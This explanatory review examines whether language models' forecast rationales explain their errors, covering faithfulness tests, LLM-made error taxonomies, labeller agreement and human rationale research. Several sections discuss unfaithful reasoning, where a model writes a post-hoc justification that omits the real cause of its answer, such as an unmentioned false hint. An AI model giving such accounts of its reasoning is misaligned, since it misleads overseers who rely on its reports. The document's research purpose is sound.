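# Whether Written Forecast Rationales Reveal Why a Language Model Erred

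## What a forecast rationale is and what explaining an error requires

To get a forecast from a language model, a user asks a question with a deadline, such as whether a central bank will raise its interest rate in July. The model returns a probability, usually with supporting text. That text is the forecast's rationale, whether the model writes it before or after the probability. When the forecast misses, researchers tend to go back to the rationale and name a cause, such as that the model gave too much weight to a rumour or never found the one fact that mattered.

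Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, put 287 questions to forecasting agents built on eight recent models, and read the agents' working text on eight of the questions. One question was whether ISRO, India's space agency, would launch the uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September 2026, which it did not. When the agents could search only the web, with later pages screened out, four of the eight agents put the chance of a launch between 0.50 and 0.75. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 cited a ground-station window from social media over the programme head's more recent guidance, which put the launch at the end of 2026 or later. Wang, Wang and Deng attributed this to models giving more weight to how specific a report is than to its source and date.

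That explanation is plausible, but it is a causal claim. It implies that the probability would have been lower if the social-media report had counted for less. The agents' text cannot establish this, because it is only an account written by the system whose behaviour needs explaining. There is better evidence in the forecasts the models made when they searched only a news archive that lacked the report. All eight then put the probability of a launch at 0.40 or below. Even this comparison does not isolate the report's effect, since the archive and the web differed in many other ways. The agents' text also came from an earlier run than the published probabilities it is meant to explain.

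### From question to number

A model forecaster usually reads the question and the rules for settling it, retrieves news or other documents, writes out some reasoning and states a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots and people, has published the prompt for its own spring 2026 bots. The bot receives the question, the resolution criteria and several paragraphs of news summary. It then writes down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario each for No and Yes. Finally, it writes its rationale, followed by the probability.

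Each piece of text a language model produces depends on the text before it. In the Metaculus format the reasons come before the number, so they can at least influence it, though experiments suggest that the two sometimes don't match. Wang, Wang and Deng used the opposite order, with models returning the probability first and a short rationale at the end. A rationale written after the number cannot have produced it, but can still correctly report how the model reached it if the model had already worked through the question in a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many current models generate before they answer. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) had their models argue both sides, commit to an initial probability, check it for overconfidence and then answer again, so some of the text comes before the first number and some after.

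A published forecast often doesn't come from any single rationale. The same prompt gives somewhat different probabilities on different runs (sampling noise), and many builders reduce this noise by combining several forecasts. The bot that won the spring tournament combines several runs, according to Metaculus, and the best open-source entry takes the median of several different models. If five runs give 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, the median forecast is 0.55, and four of the five rationales support a different number. In the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a supervising model also reconciles the reasoning of several agents, and a statistical correction then shifts the result.

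The text available to the analyst also varies. It may be a published comment, as in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets the probabilities of three forecasting systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) beside the reasons each system supplied. It may be the whole reasoning trace, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can normally record. The developer of a closed model can instead provide only a summary, which adds a second layer of reporting, or nothing. Even an open-weight model may return no reasoning. When Karkar and Chopra told DeepSeek-R1 to spell out its reasoning, they got back only an answer and a confidence figure.

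Agents that search also leave a log of their queries and the pages they opened. The log can show whether the model saw a given article, but not how much the article affected the forecast, and a written rationale is weak evidence of that too. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, call the usual practice of forecasting agents narrative aggregation. The agent lists evidence, weighs it in words and gives a probability, with no explicit calculation from the evidence to the number. In their alternative, the agent states a starting probability and a multiplier on the odds for each further factor, and a fixed formula computes the final probability. From a starting probability of 0.40 (odds of 2 to 3), a multiplier of 1.5 brings the odds to 1 and the probability to 0.50.

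An analyst can dispute that 1.5, although the model's reasons for choosing it raise the same problem again. An ordinary rationale gives no such number, so an analyst who writes "overweighted recent news" has to infer the weight.

### What one miss is worth

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 0.8, about 80% happen.

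Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 0.8, and eight of them happen. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each event that happens and 0.8² = 0.64 for each that doesn't, for an average of 0.16. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet two of them look very bad on their own. If the forecaster had said 0.99 every time, the squared errors for the eight events that happened would have been close to zero, but the average would have been worse, at about 0.196.

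More generally, let *q* be the chance of the event given what anyone could have known at the time, and *p* the stated probability. The expected score is then

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term measures a fault in the forecast. The second comes from uncertainty in the world, and better reasoning from the same information does not reduce it. On any one question, the analyst sees a single outcome and never sees *q*.

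A reasonable forecast can still miss, which is easy to forget when collecting failures. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes among its failure cases a model that gave a probability of 0.1 to its guess that the pope elected in May 2025 would be named "Pius". The new pope chose Leo. The diagnosis was that the model had relied on general knowledge of papal names. That is a fair description of its text, but a forecast of 0.1 ought to miss nine times in ten. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) studied its 100 largest squared errors, and choosing the worst scores in this way probably includes some forecasts that were unlucky rather than badly judged.

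A miss counts more heavily against a model the more confident its forecast was. Wang, Wang and Deng asked eight models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave probabilities from 0.72 to 0.99, and the film took $43.1 million. A well-calibrated model would miss more than a quarter of the time at 0.72, but only once in a hundred at 0.99. All eight forecasts were about the same film, so the misses amount to one surprise, not eight separate ones. The film also opened below every published forecast, so industry analysts were surprised too.

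Checking whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated requires many forecasts. The same study sorted each model's forecasts into ten bands and compared the average probability in each band with the share of events that happened. When both models could search the archive and the web, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly equal in accuracy, but the average gap between probability and outcome was 0.058 for Astra and 0.110 for Opus. Miscalibration of this kind is a property of the whole set of forecasts, so reading one rationale will not reveal it.

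On average, the best systems now make few errors that professionals would avoid. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

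### Three questions about a rationale

Diagnoses of forecasting errors often conflate whether the rationale is sound, whether it agrees with the numerical forecast, and whether it produced that forecast. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

A reader who knows the subject can judge whether a rationale's reasoning is sound. Preferring a social-media report to a later statement from the head of the programme is a weak argument. Relying on an industry consensus about box-office takings is a fairly good one, although it failed. Checking whether the rationale agrees with the forecast takes less knowledge of the world, because the reader only has to compare the text with the probability. Three paragraphs of serious doubts, for example, do not fit a probability of 0.95. Whether the reasons produced the probability is a causal question that reading alone does not settle.

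A rationale can be a bad argument but a correct report of what produced the forecast, or the reverse. If the social-media report really did raise the model's forecast for the Gaganyaan launch, and the model wrote that it did, then the rationale was a bad argument but an accurate account. A rationale that correctly reports what produced the forecast is usually called "faithful". An analyst looking for the cause of an error should hope for a rationale that is unsound but faithful, because the flaw in the written reasoning is then the one that caused the error.

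The troublesome case is post-hoc justification, where the model composes reasons for an answer it reached in some other way. Barez, Wu and colleagues give a simple example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may go through the normal derivation, write 32 at the end and never mention the hint. A reader would attribute the error to faulty addition, but the hint caused it.

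Barez and colleagues set three requirements for a justification: it must follow proper standards of reasoning, the conclusion must depend on it, and it must disclose all the relevant causes. Their test for dependence is to negate an assertion and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the assertion was irrelevant. They call reasoning "faithful" only if it meets all three requirements, so a bad argument is unfaithful by definition. That makes their definition awkward for studying errors, and the narrower sense of the word is more useful here.

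In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) define faithful reasoning without reference to accuracy. Reasoning is faithful if its position carries through coherently to the answer, and if inserting contrary reasoning changes either the model's further reasoning or its answer. They tested twelve open models on tasks such as mathematics, code and law, and found that accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness once they controlled for model and task.

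### Two definitions of faithful reasoning

The gap between agreeing with an answer and producing it has a precise form in work by Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small models on arithmetic problems with one written step between problem and answer, for example

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

(The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.)

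Under the paper's consistency-based definition, reasoning is faithful if the model writes the correct step and the correct answer for every problem. A reader can check this from the text alone. Under the intervention-based definition, the experimenter replaces the written step and observes the model's answer. For example, the experimenter might change 18 − 19 to 50 − 19. A model that computes from the written step now answers 31, which the paper calls stepwise reasoning. A model that computes directly from the original problem still answers 96, which the paper calls skip-step reasoning. To be fully faithful in this stronger sense, a model must reason stepwise and write the correct step.

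Without the replacement, a stepwise model and a skip-step model can write exactly the same text. A skip-step model that always writes correct chains therefore passes the consistency check but fails the intervention. Error-free training examples do not determine which rule a model learns, because either rule, or a mixture of the two, fits them perfectly. In the experiments, though, the models learned to rely on the written step when errors in the training data were rare. When the written steps in the data were noisy enough, the models learned to skip them.

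Both definitions require the reasoning to be correct. That suits arithmetic, but an analyst studying a failed forecast is looking for a wrong step that the model really used. The test of whether the answer depends on the reasoning still applies. Suppose a model writes that a central bank's committee voted unanimously last month, that inflation is falling and that the bank will therefore probably leave its rate alone, and then gives a probability of 0.85 that the rate won't change. An experimenter changes the text to a split vote and rising inflation, lets the model continue from there, and gets 0.85 again in repeated runs. The model may have based the number on general knowledge that central banks mostly leave rates unchanged. If the bank then raises its rate, an analyst who blames a misreading of the vote will be wrong, because the forecast didn't depend on what the text said about the vote.

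This test requires editing the reasoning partway through, which is hard with closed models. Han and colleagues found that developers often protect the reasoning trace against tampering, for instance with signature checks. When the researchers instead supplied the altered reasoning as part of the conversation, the models often responded as if the user had written it.

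## Error lists made by reading rationales

An error taxonomy classifies failed forecasts by type of mistake. To make one, researchers usually pick out forecasts that went badly, read each rationale knowing the outcome, give it a label such as "recency bias", and count the labels. The result is often a table of percentages that looks like a measurement of what goes wrong inside the model.

Researchers may derive the error categories from the rationales they are studying. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026), which concerns questions about numerical data rather than news events, describes this procedure in detail. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a sample of another model's wrong answers, each paired with the correct answer, and the instruction "The agent answered wrong. Analyze where the error happened." They then had Gemini sort its descriptions into fewer than ten categories,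 choosing the most relevant when a description fitted several. Gemini returned seven categories, which the researchers extended and rearranged by hand.

Telling a labeller to find an error makes sense when the data determine the right answer. A missed forecast may contain no error, but a labeller told to find one will probably report one anyway.

### News that turned right answers into wrong ones

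Karkar and Chopra studied how news affects language models' forecasts. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction sites, covering January to July 2025, and cut them to 392 by removing thinly traded and frivolous ones. From these they drew 150, with 25 each on politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (all since replaced by newer models) answered every question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created.

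News made almost no difference overall. Across all models and categories, 382 of 600 answers were correct without news and 373 with it. Accuracy rose in some categories and fell in others. The largest changes were GPT-4.1's rise from 40% to 68% on finance and DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% on entertainment. Each category had only 25 questions, so these were net changes of seven questions each, and many of the others were one or two. At this sample size, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

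Accuracy is the safer measure in this study because some of the Brier scores cannot be right. GPT-4.1 without news answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but has a Brier score of 0.40. If every probability fell on the same side of 0.5 as the model's answer, the 22 right answers could contribute at most 0.25 each and the 3 wrong ones at most 1 each, so the average could be no higher than 0.34. The prompt used the word "confidence", and the scoring may sometimes have treated confidence in a No as the probability of a Yes.

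Karkar and Chopra then read the responses and named three ways news harmed the forecasts. In recency bias, the model gives recent news too much weight relative to longer trends. In rumour overweighting, it relies on unconfirmed reports. In definition drift, the news changes how the model interprets a term in the question. Karkar and Chopra illustrate each label with one question and give no counts.

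The example of recency bias is a question about whether the S&P 500 share index would stand above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, which it did not. The model put the chance at 0.34 without news and at 0.54 with snippets about record highs and analysts' raised targets. Karkar and Chopra concluded that the latest headlines had dominated. The transcripts also allow another explanation. Without news, the model lacked the index's current level, so it went through several cases and put the chance at 50% to 65% if the index was already at 6,000 or higher. The news showed that the index had just climbed back to about 6,000, so a forecast of 0.54 is roughly in line with the model's earlier reasoning. The headlines may also have influenced the forecast, but the text gives no particular reason to think so.

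Karkar and Chopra's example of rumour overweighting is a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. In their main text, the model moves from a No with 0.85 confidence to a Yes with 0.65 after reading headlines from late April and May that called a rise to 150% likely. In the transcript in their appendix, however, the probability of a Yes rises only from 0.12 to 0.42, so the model answers No both times, which is correct. The forecast also dates from 11 April, so the model should not have seen those headlines. The news in the transcript did include reports that the tariff already stood at up to 145%, which is a good reason to think 150% within reach. The label "rumour overweighting" therefore doesn't fit the published transcript, though it may fit some other run.

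Definition drift has much better support, because the transcript shows the model misreading the question. The question was whether "MATS applications" would open in March, and they did. Without news, the model took MATS for an academic programme that usually opens its applications in March, and gave a probability of 0.58. With news, it rewrote the question as one about the Mid-America Trucking Show, reasoned that exhibitors sign up months before a March event, and gave 0.35.

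Karkar and Chopra chose cases in which news made the models' answers worse. The same tendency to follow recent headlines may have produced GPT-4.1's extra correct answers on finance, where nobody would call it a bias. If the models generally gave recent news too much weight, they should have done clearly worse with it, but they did not over 600 pairs of answers.

### The hundred worst merger forecasts

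*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* gives counts of errors by cause. Its system forecasts whether an announced takeover will go through. Research agents collect filings, shareholdings and commentary, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o makes the forecast from the agents' reports. The researchers did not let the agents search the open web because they feared the agents would find the outcomes. From 1,115 test forecasts on 404 deals, the researchers took the 100 with the largest squared errors and had GPT-5 assign each a single "primary root cause".

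| Label | Forecasts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, stale or incorrect context | 60 | The prompt lacked a fact that mattered, or had it wrong |
| Missed signal | 20 | The prompt contained the fact, but the model under-weighted it |
| Miscalibration | 17 | The model named the right risks but gave the wrong probability |
| Structural limit | 3 | An outside shock that nobody could have foreseen decided the outcome |
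| Hallucination | 0 | The model introduced a false fact that was not in the prompt |

The researchers concluded that most of the large errors came from missing information rather than faulty reasoning, and some of their examples are persuasive. The model gave a probability of 0.81 to a deal that failed, and its prompt did not mention a shareholder with more than 30% of the shares who could block it. It gave 0.20 to a deal that went through, because the prompt described a bid that had lapsed in 2019 and left out the live offer from 2025.

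The researchers also write that in each example the missing fact "would have flipped the conclusion", but the classification didn't test this claim. One failed deal had a forecast of 0.65, and the missing fact was that two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote had recommended against it. When the researchers added one such recommendation to a sample deal, its forecast fell by nine points. The same drop would have left the failed deal's forecast above 0.5.

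A more serious gap is that nobody counted how often the prompts for the successful forecasts also lacked an important fact. They may often have done so. In a separate check, the system's reports covered on average only 50.2% of a checklist of the main risks and safeguards visible when each deal was announced. This isn't the same measure, because a report can omit something that the prompt contained, but it suggests that a reader who looks for an omission will usually find one. If the prompts for the successful forecasts lacked as many important facts, the figure of 60 would be little help in explaining why the others failed.

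The 100 forecasts also cover fewer than 100 deals. The system forecast each deal nearly three times on average, at different dates, so a deal it repeatedly got wrong could appear on the list several times.

### Labels a reader can check

"Missing context" is a good label because much of it can be checked. Someone with the prompt and the public record can establish that a fact was available on the forecast date but missing from the prompt. "Hallucination" and "definition drift" can also be checked, since the false statement or wrong reading appears in the rationale. Finding such an error does not show whether it affected the forecast.

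A reader checking the label "missed signal" can confirm that the fact was in the prompt, but not that the model under-weighted it, because the reader can see neither the weight the model gave the fact nor the weight it deserved. The labeller is likely to infer the deserved weight from the outcome, reasoning that because the fact pointed towards failure and the deal failed, the fact should have counted for more. The labels "recency bias" and "rumour overweighting" have the same weakness.

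"Miscalibration" is an even weaker category, because a single forecast cannot show it. A model that named the right risks but forecast the wrong outcome may have been unlucky.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang, Yueh-Han and Steinhardt, 2024) described a system that gave too few very high and very low probabilities, and suggested that safety training had taught the underlying model to hedge. A reader objected that one printed example showed a failure to reason about time rather than poor calibration, because the system hedged on a question about 30 November even though it seemed to have information from that day. The reader was unsure which cut-off date the example used. One of the researchers called the objection a good point, but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from examples the team had picked by hand. The researchers and the reader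 had explained the hedging differently, and the text of the example was not enough to determine which explanation was right.

It can be hard to tell even whether the evidence was missing or misread. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models settle 1,189 market questions after the event, all from the same retrieved sources. Kota separates "retrieval failure", where the sources lacked the answer, from "shared bias", where they contained it and all three models misread it. "Retrieval failure" fits a question about whether Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources on the show's hosts named him. Kota's example of "shared bias" is a question about whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed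 that the bill had become law, and all three models answered No. Kota blames a shared habit of caution, but "retrieval failure" would fit just as well because the sources lacked that decisive confirmation.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, focused more on errors a reader can verify. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had four chatbots score the 35 shares in Spain's main index on their chances of beating the market. They judged the reasoning separately from the later returns and sorted the faults into 22 types. In one case, a chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group, a different company. In another, it reported a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct sum was 0.56. A reader can identify both errors without knowing the share's later return, and the second raised the score by 0.15. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk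 don't give error rates because, they say, the rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model and vary between runs.

### Selection on bad outcomes

Even perfect forecasts produce a list of worst errors. If 1,000 forecasts of 5% are perfectly calibrated, about 50 of the events will happen. Those 50 forecasts will each have a squared error of (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025, and the other 950 will each have 0.0025, so the 50 will top the list. A labeller who must name a cause for each will name 50 causes, even though none of the forecasts was at fault.

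Bad forecasts can also stay off the list. Suppose the set also included 100 forecasts of 60% for events whose real chance was 30%. About 70 of the events wouldn't happen, giving those forecasts a squared error of 0.36, and the rest of the forecasts would have an error of 0.16. All 100 would rank below the 50 blameless misses. Sorting by squared error puts confident forecasts that missed at the top, whether or not the confidence was reasonable.

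The merger study's list includes fairly ordinary misses. One is a forecast of 0.45 for a deal that went through, a squared error of about 0.30. There seems to have been a fault here, because the prompt didn't mention that the shareholders of both companies had already approved the merger. The score alone would not suggest a fault, since 0.45 is close to even odds.

Someone who reads only failures also can't see how often the same behaviour succeeds. Wang and colleagues counted a question as failed if its Brier score, averaged over their eight models, was above 0.25. By that standard, 11 questions failed only when the models had search tools, and 41 failed only when they didn't. Someone who read only the 11 could easily conclude that search does harm. Another 76 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, failed with and without search.

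More forecasts can show that something is wrong without showing what. If 120 of the 1,000 events had happened instead of 50, the forecasts would clearly have been too low as a group. But reading only the rationales for those 120 events would be a poor way to find out why, because the same fault would probably also affect the forecasts for the 880 events that did not happen.

### One cause each, from one labeller

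A forecast can go wrong for several reasons at once, as when the prompt lacks one important fact and the model neglects another, but GPT-5 had to put each merger forecast under a single heading. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how such a rule can change error counts, using mathematics problems rather than forecasts. Claude Sonnet 5 checked 1,546 wrong answers from twelve models for each type of error separately, and found evidence of more than one type in half of them (50.1%). Beesetty's program then gave each answer one label by checking the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Depending on the order, the main category's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Swapping two checks changed the most common error for eleven of the twelve models.

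Beesetty also had native speakers of the eleven languages in the test judge a sample. The usual measure of agreement between labellers is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On whether an answer was correct, the speakers and the labelling model had a kappa of 0.932. On whether a wrong answer belonged in the main category, they agreed 50.7% of the time, against 45.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.093.

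A second group of speakers agreed with the first at 0.659, which suggests that people can apply such categories consistently. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the speakers' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so the main problem was the original labelling prompt. The merger study reports no comparison of GPT-5's labels with anyone else's, so readers cannot tell how much GPT-5's figures of 60, 20 and 17 depend on the wording of one prompt. Karkar and Chopra report no such check either.

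Raw agreement can overstate a labeller's reliability. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on tasks with checkable answers, GPT-5.6 and two human annotators each decided which of 17 error codes applied to 60 failed runs. They agreed on 88.0% of the decisions, but kappa was only 0.538, which implies that they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. If most codes don't apply to most runs, labellers will often agree because they both leave a code unused. The two people agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with them, so the model was not clearly less reliable than they were.

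The closest thing to an agreement check on forecast rationales comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, though it scored rationales instead of sorting errors. Claude Sonnet 4 gave each rationale 1 to 5 points on each of five aspects, including its choice of sources and its handling of uncertainty. On 170 rationales, human raters who saw neither the forecasting model's name nor Claude's scores differed from Claude by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% of their ratings were within one point of Claude's. These figures don't show strong agreement, because two raters who each tossed a coin to choose between 3 and 4 would differ by 0.5 points on average and always be within one point. The paper gives no figure corrected for chance.

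### Reading with the outcome in hand

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and they can easily find an explanation that fits it. Yang and colleagues compare two questions about the price of bitcoin, for 4 and 9 July 2025. They write that web sources made the forecasts worse for 4 July and better for 9 July, because the first list of sources included unreliable price-prediction sites and the second was more coherent. But when they describe the scores, they write that the sources helped for 4 July and hurt for 9 July. One of the two statements is presumably a slip. If the first is wrong, they have given a plausible explanation for something that didn't happen. At least one price-prediction site, CoinCodex, appears in both lists, so they could easily have explained the opposite result too.

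A machine labeller can make a similar mistake when it is given the reference answer. In Beesetty's test, the Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems had lost a clause saying that one character's puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, and most of the models' answers followed the text. The labelling model attributed 27 of the 32 answers to the solver noticing a detail and then dropping it. Two groups of native speakers, who had the same reference answer, chose that explanation in 4 and 8 cases. Forecasters face a similar situation whenever the evidence available at the time pointed away from the eventual outcome.

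Researchers can guard against both hindsight and selection with modest effort. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines debates between models. Three annotators described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates without seeing the list of categories, then assigned every label that applied. The researchers also used a prompt that withheld the outcome to label 500 debates that had ended correctly, and compared the two sets. An error that is equally common in both is a poor explanation of failure. The same design would work well for forecasts. An analyst could mix hits and misses, hide the outcomes, and check whether the label "ignored a key fact" is more common among the misses.

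### What reading is good for

Reading rationales is still useful. It takes little effort, and it turns up possible causes of error that readers would be unlikely to find in a table of scores. Someone looking at GPT-5's accuracy on technology questions, for example, would not guess that a model had confused an academic programme with a trucking show. The merger study's examples of missing facts also show its developers what to fix, since an outdated bid in the prompt is worth correcting whether or not it caused the error.

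Reading a rationale can also suggest an experiment to test a diagnosis. For the MATS question, a researcher could write out the programme's full name, leave the news snippets unchanged, and see whether the forecast recovers. For the S&P 500 question, a researcher would also need to give the model only the current level of the index, without the headlines. If the forecast is then about 0.54, recency bias is the wrong label. If it stays near 0.34 until the headlines are added, Karkar and Chopra were probably right.

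## Studies of human forecasters' explanations

Psychologists have studied the reasons people write for their forecasts for much longer than anyone has studied a model's. Some researchers have examined whether the text of a rationale predicts the forecast's accuracy. In a separate, older line of research, others have examined whether people can correctly report what influenced their own judgments.

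### Sixty signs of good or bad judgment

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 forecast-rationale pairs from a 2011–2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The sample included each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. The median length was 35 words.

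The researchers described sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and stated in advance how they expected each to relate to accuracy. For example, "statistical reasoning" means deriving a base rate (how often such events usually happen) from past cases, and "simplification bias" means oversimplifying a complex question. GPT-4o used the question, the probability and the rationale to score each pattern 0 for absent, 1 for partial or mixed, or 2 for clear. The researchers then fitted a regression that combined the scores into one number, and tested it on forecasts they had held back.

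The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, measured by comparing its Brier score with that of the local crowd (the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts). Among people who had explained their forecasts on at least ten questions, the score's correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season was 0.51. The corresponding correlations for older text-analysis methods, which rely largely on vocabulary, were 0.06 and 0.39.

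The combined score was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best. When the researchers sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by score, average accuracy rose by 0.24 from the lowest group to the third, but by 0.08 from the seventh to the ninth. The contrast was sharper for single forecasts, with gains of 0.09 at the bottom and 0.02 at the top.

GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the questions from 2011 to 2015, so the researchers also tested the method on 42,809 rationales from a separate experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the training data ended. Without refitting the regression, they found correlations of 0.16 per forecast and 0.46 per forecaster. Memorized outcomes therefore can't account for most of the result.

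The individual labels are less reliable than the combined score. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed moderately on the labels (kappa 0.59). But when GPT-4o scored the patterns one at a time instead of all together, only 59.6% of its scores stayed the same. So whether a rationale counts as showing "confirmation bias" depends partly on which other patterns are scored with it.

### What human raters reward

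In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. For the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating correlated only weakly with the forecast's accuracy (0.07, against 0.23 for the combined score). It correlated much more strongly with the square root of the word count (0.62), although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast (−0.03 in this sample). Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of poor accuracy when Karvetski and colleagues considered all the patterns together.

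The comparison is a little unfair to the raters. GPT-4o saw the probability and they did not, which must have made it harder for them to spot an overconfident forecast. The researchers also fitted the combined score to accuracy but used the human ratings unadjusted. In the 2025 data, where participants rated how helpful a rationale was, human ratings did slightly better than the combined score per forecast (0.19 against 0.16) and worse per forecaster (0.33 against 0.46). The ratings again tended to be higher for longer rationales. An analyst who finds a long rationale full of facts convincing should probably discount that impression.

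### What a correlation of 0.19 allows

The combined score has a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts (0.19² ≈ 0.036). On a straight-line fit, a forecast whose rationale scores one standard deviation below average is expected to be 0.19 standard deviations less accurate than average. Actual accuracy varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.036) ≈ 0.98, compared with 1 when the score is ignored.

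If both measures followed bell curves, the chance that the better-scoring of two randomly chosen rationales came with the more accurate forecast would be

1/2 + arcsin(0.19)/π ≈ 0.56.

For two forecasters and a correlation of 0.51, the same formula gives 0.67.

Luck in the outcomes accounts for much of the weak correlation for single forecasts, and it limits every predictor. In a comparison across seasons, a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, and the combined score reached 0.16. So the text contains useful information, but a low score on one failed forecast should only slightly raise an analyst's suspicion of poor judgment.

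Even a much higher correlation would not identify the cause of an error, because a pattern can be more common among careful forecasters without affecting their forecasts. In the model of forecaster accuracy, "Teaming Agree", a pattern concerning agreement with teammates, had one of the largest positive weights. Teamwork improved accuracy in these tournaments, and people in teams had more opportunity to mention their teammates, so the pattern may partly identify who was in a team.

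The same doubt applies to base rates. Four years earlier, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to detect comparison classes, the sets of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. One of their examples is a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. More accurate forecasters tended to write more like the second. But the second forecaster could have started from a hunch and looked up the date afterwards, and the first could have considered the launch record without mentioning it. If either forecast failed, we could not tell from the text whether the forecaster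 had relied on a base rate.

Experiments with training provide a little causal evidence. Forecasters randomly assigned to probability training wrote more rationales with statistical reasoning, and such training also improved accuracy. But it may have improved accuracy in other ways, for instance by making their forecasts less extreme. Karvetski and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and acknowledge that rationales may contain post-hoc justification.

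### Rationales written by models

No published study appears to have applied the sixty patterns to rationales written by language models, and the human results may not carry over. For example, attention to timing was one of the best signs of an accurate human forecaster, but the Metaculus prompt instructs every bot to write down how much time is left, and a pattern that appears in every rationale can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. The habits of good forecasters also may not help a model. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that telling models to start from a base rate brought no significant gain, and that telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made their Brier scores worse.

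The nearest equivalent is the scoring by Yang and colleagues, which covers five broad aspects of a rationale. GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on combining evidence, and the two tied on extracting it from their sources. These scores could help someone choose between models, but they don't explain why a particular forecast was wrong. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of football forecasts, labels the topics that 1,456 model-written rationales mention, such as injuries, recent form or betting odds. The labelling model had no access to the outcomes or the forecasting models' names, which guards against hindsight. The researchers state that a label does not establish that the topic influenced the forecast.

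### People's accounts of their own judgments

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic case against trusting self-reports. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

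In another experiment, which was closer to forecasting, sixty students estimated how people at their university had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This shifted their estimates strongly towards what that participant had done in some cases but not in others, yet the students always reported relying on the information moderately.

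Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why" questions by judging what would plausibly have influenced them, much as a stranger would. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had participants read about a job applicant and varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants then judged her and reported how each detail had affected their judgments. A second group guessed, without seeing the application, how such details would affect them.

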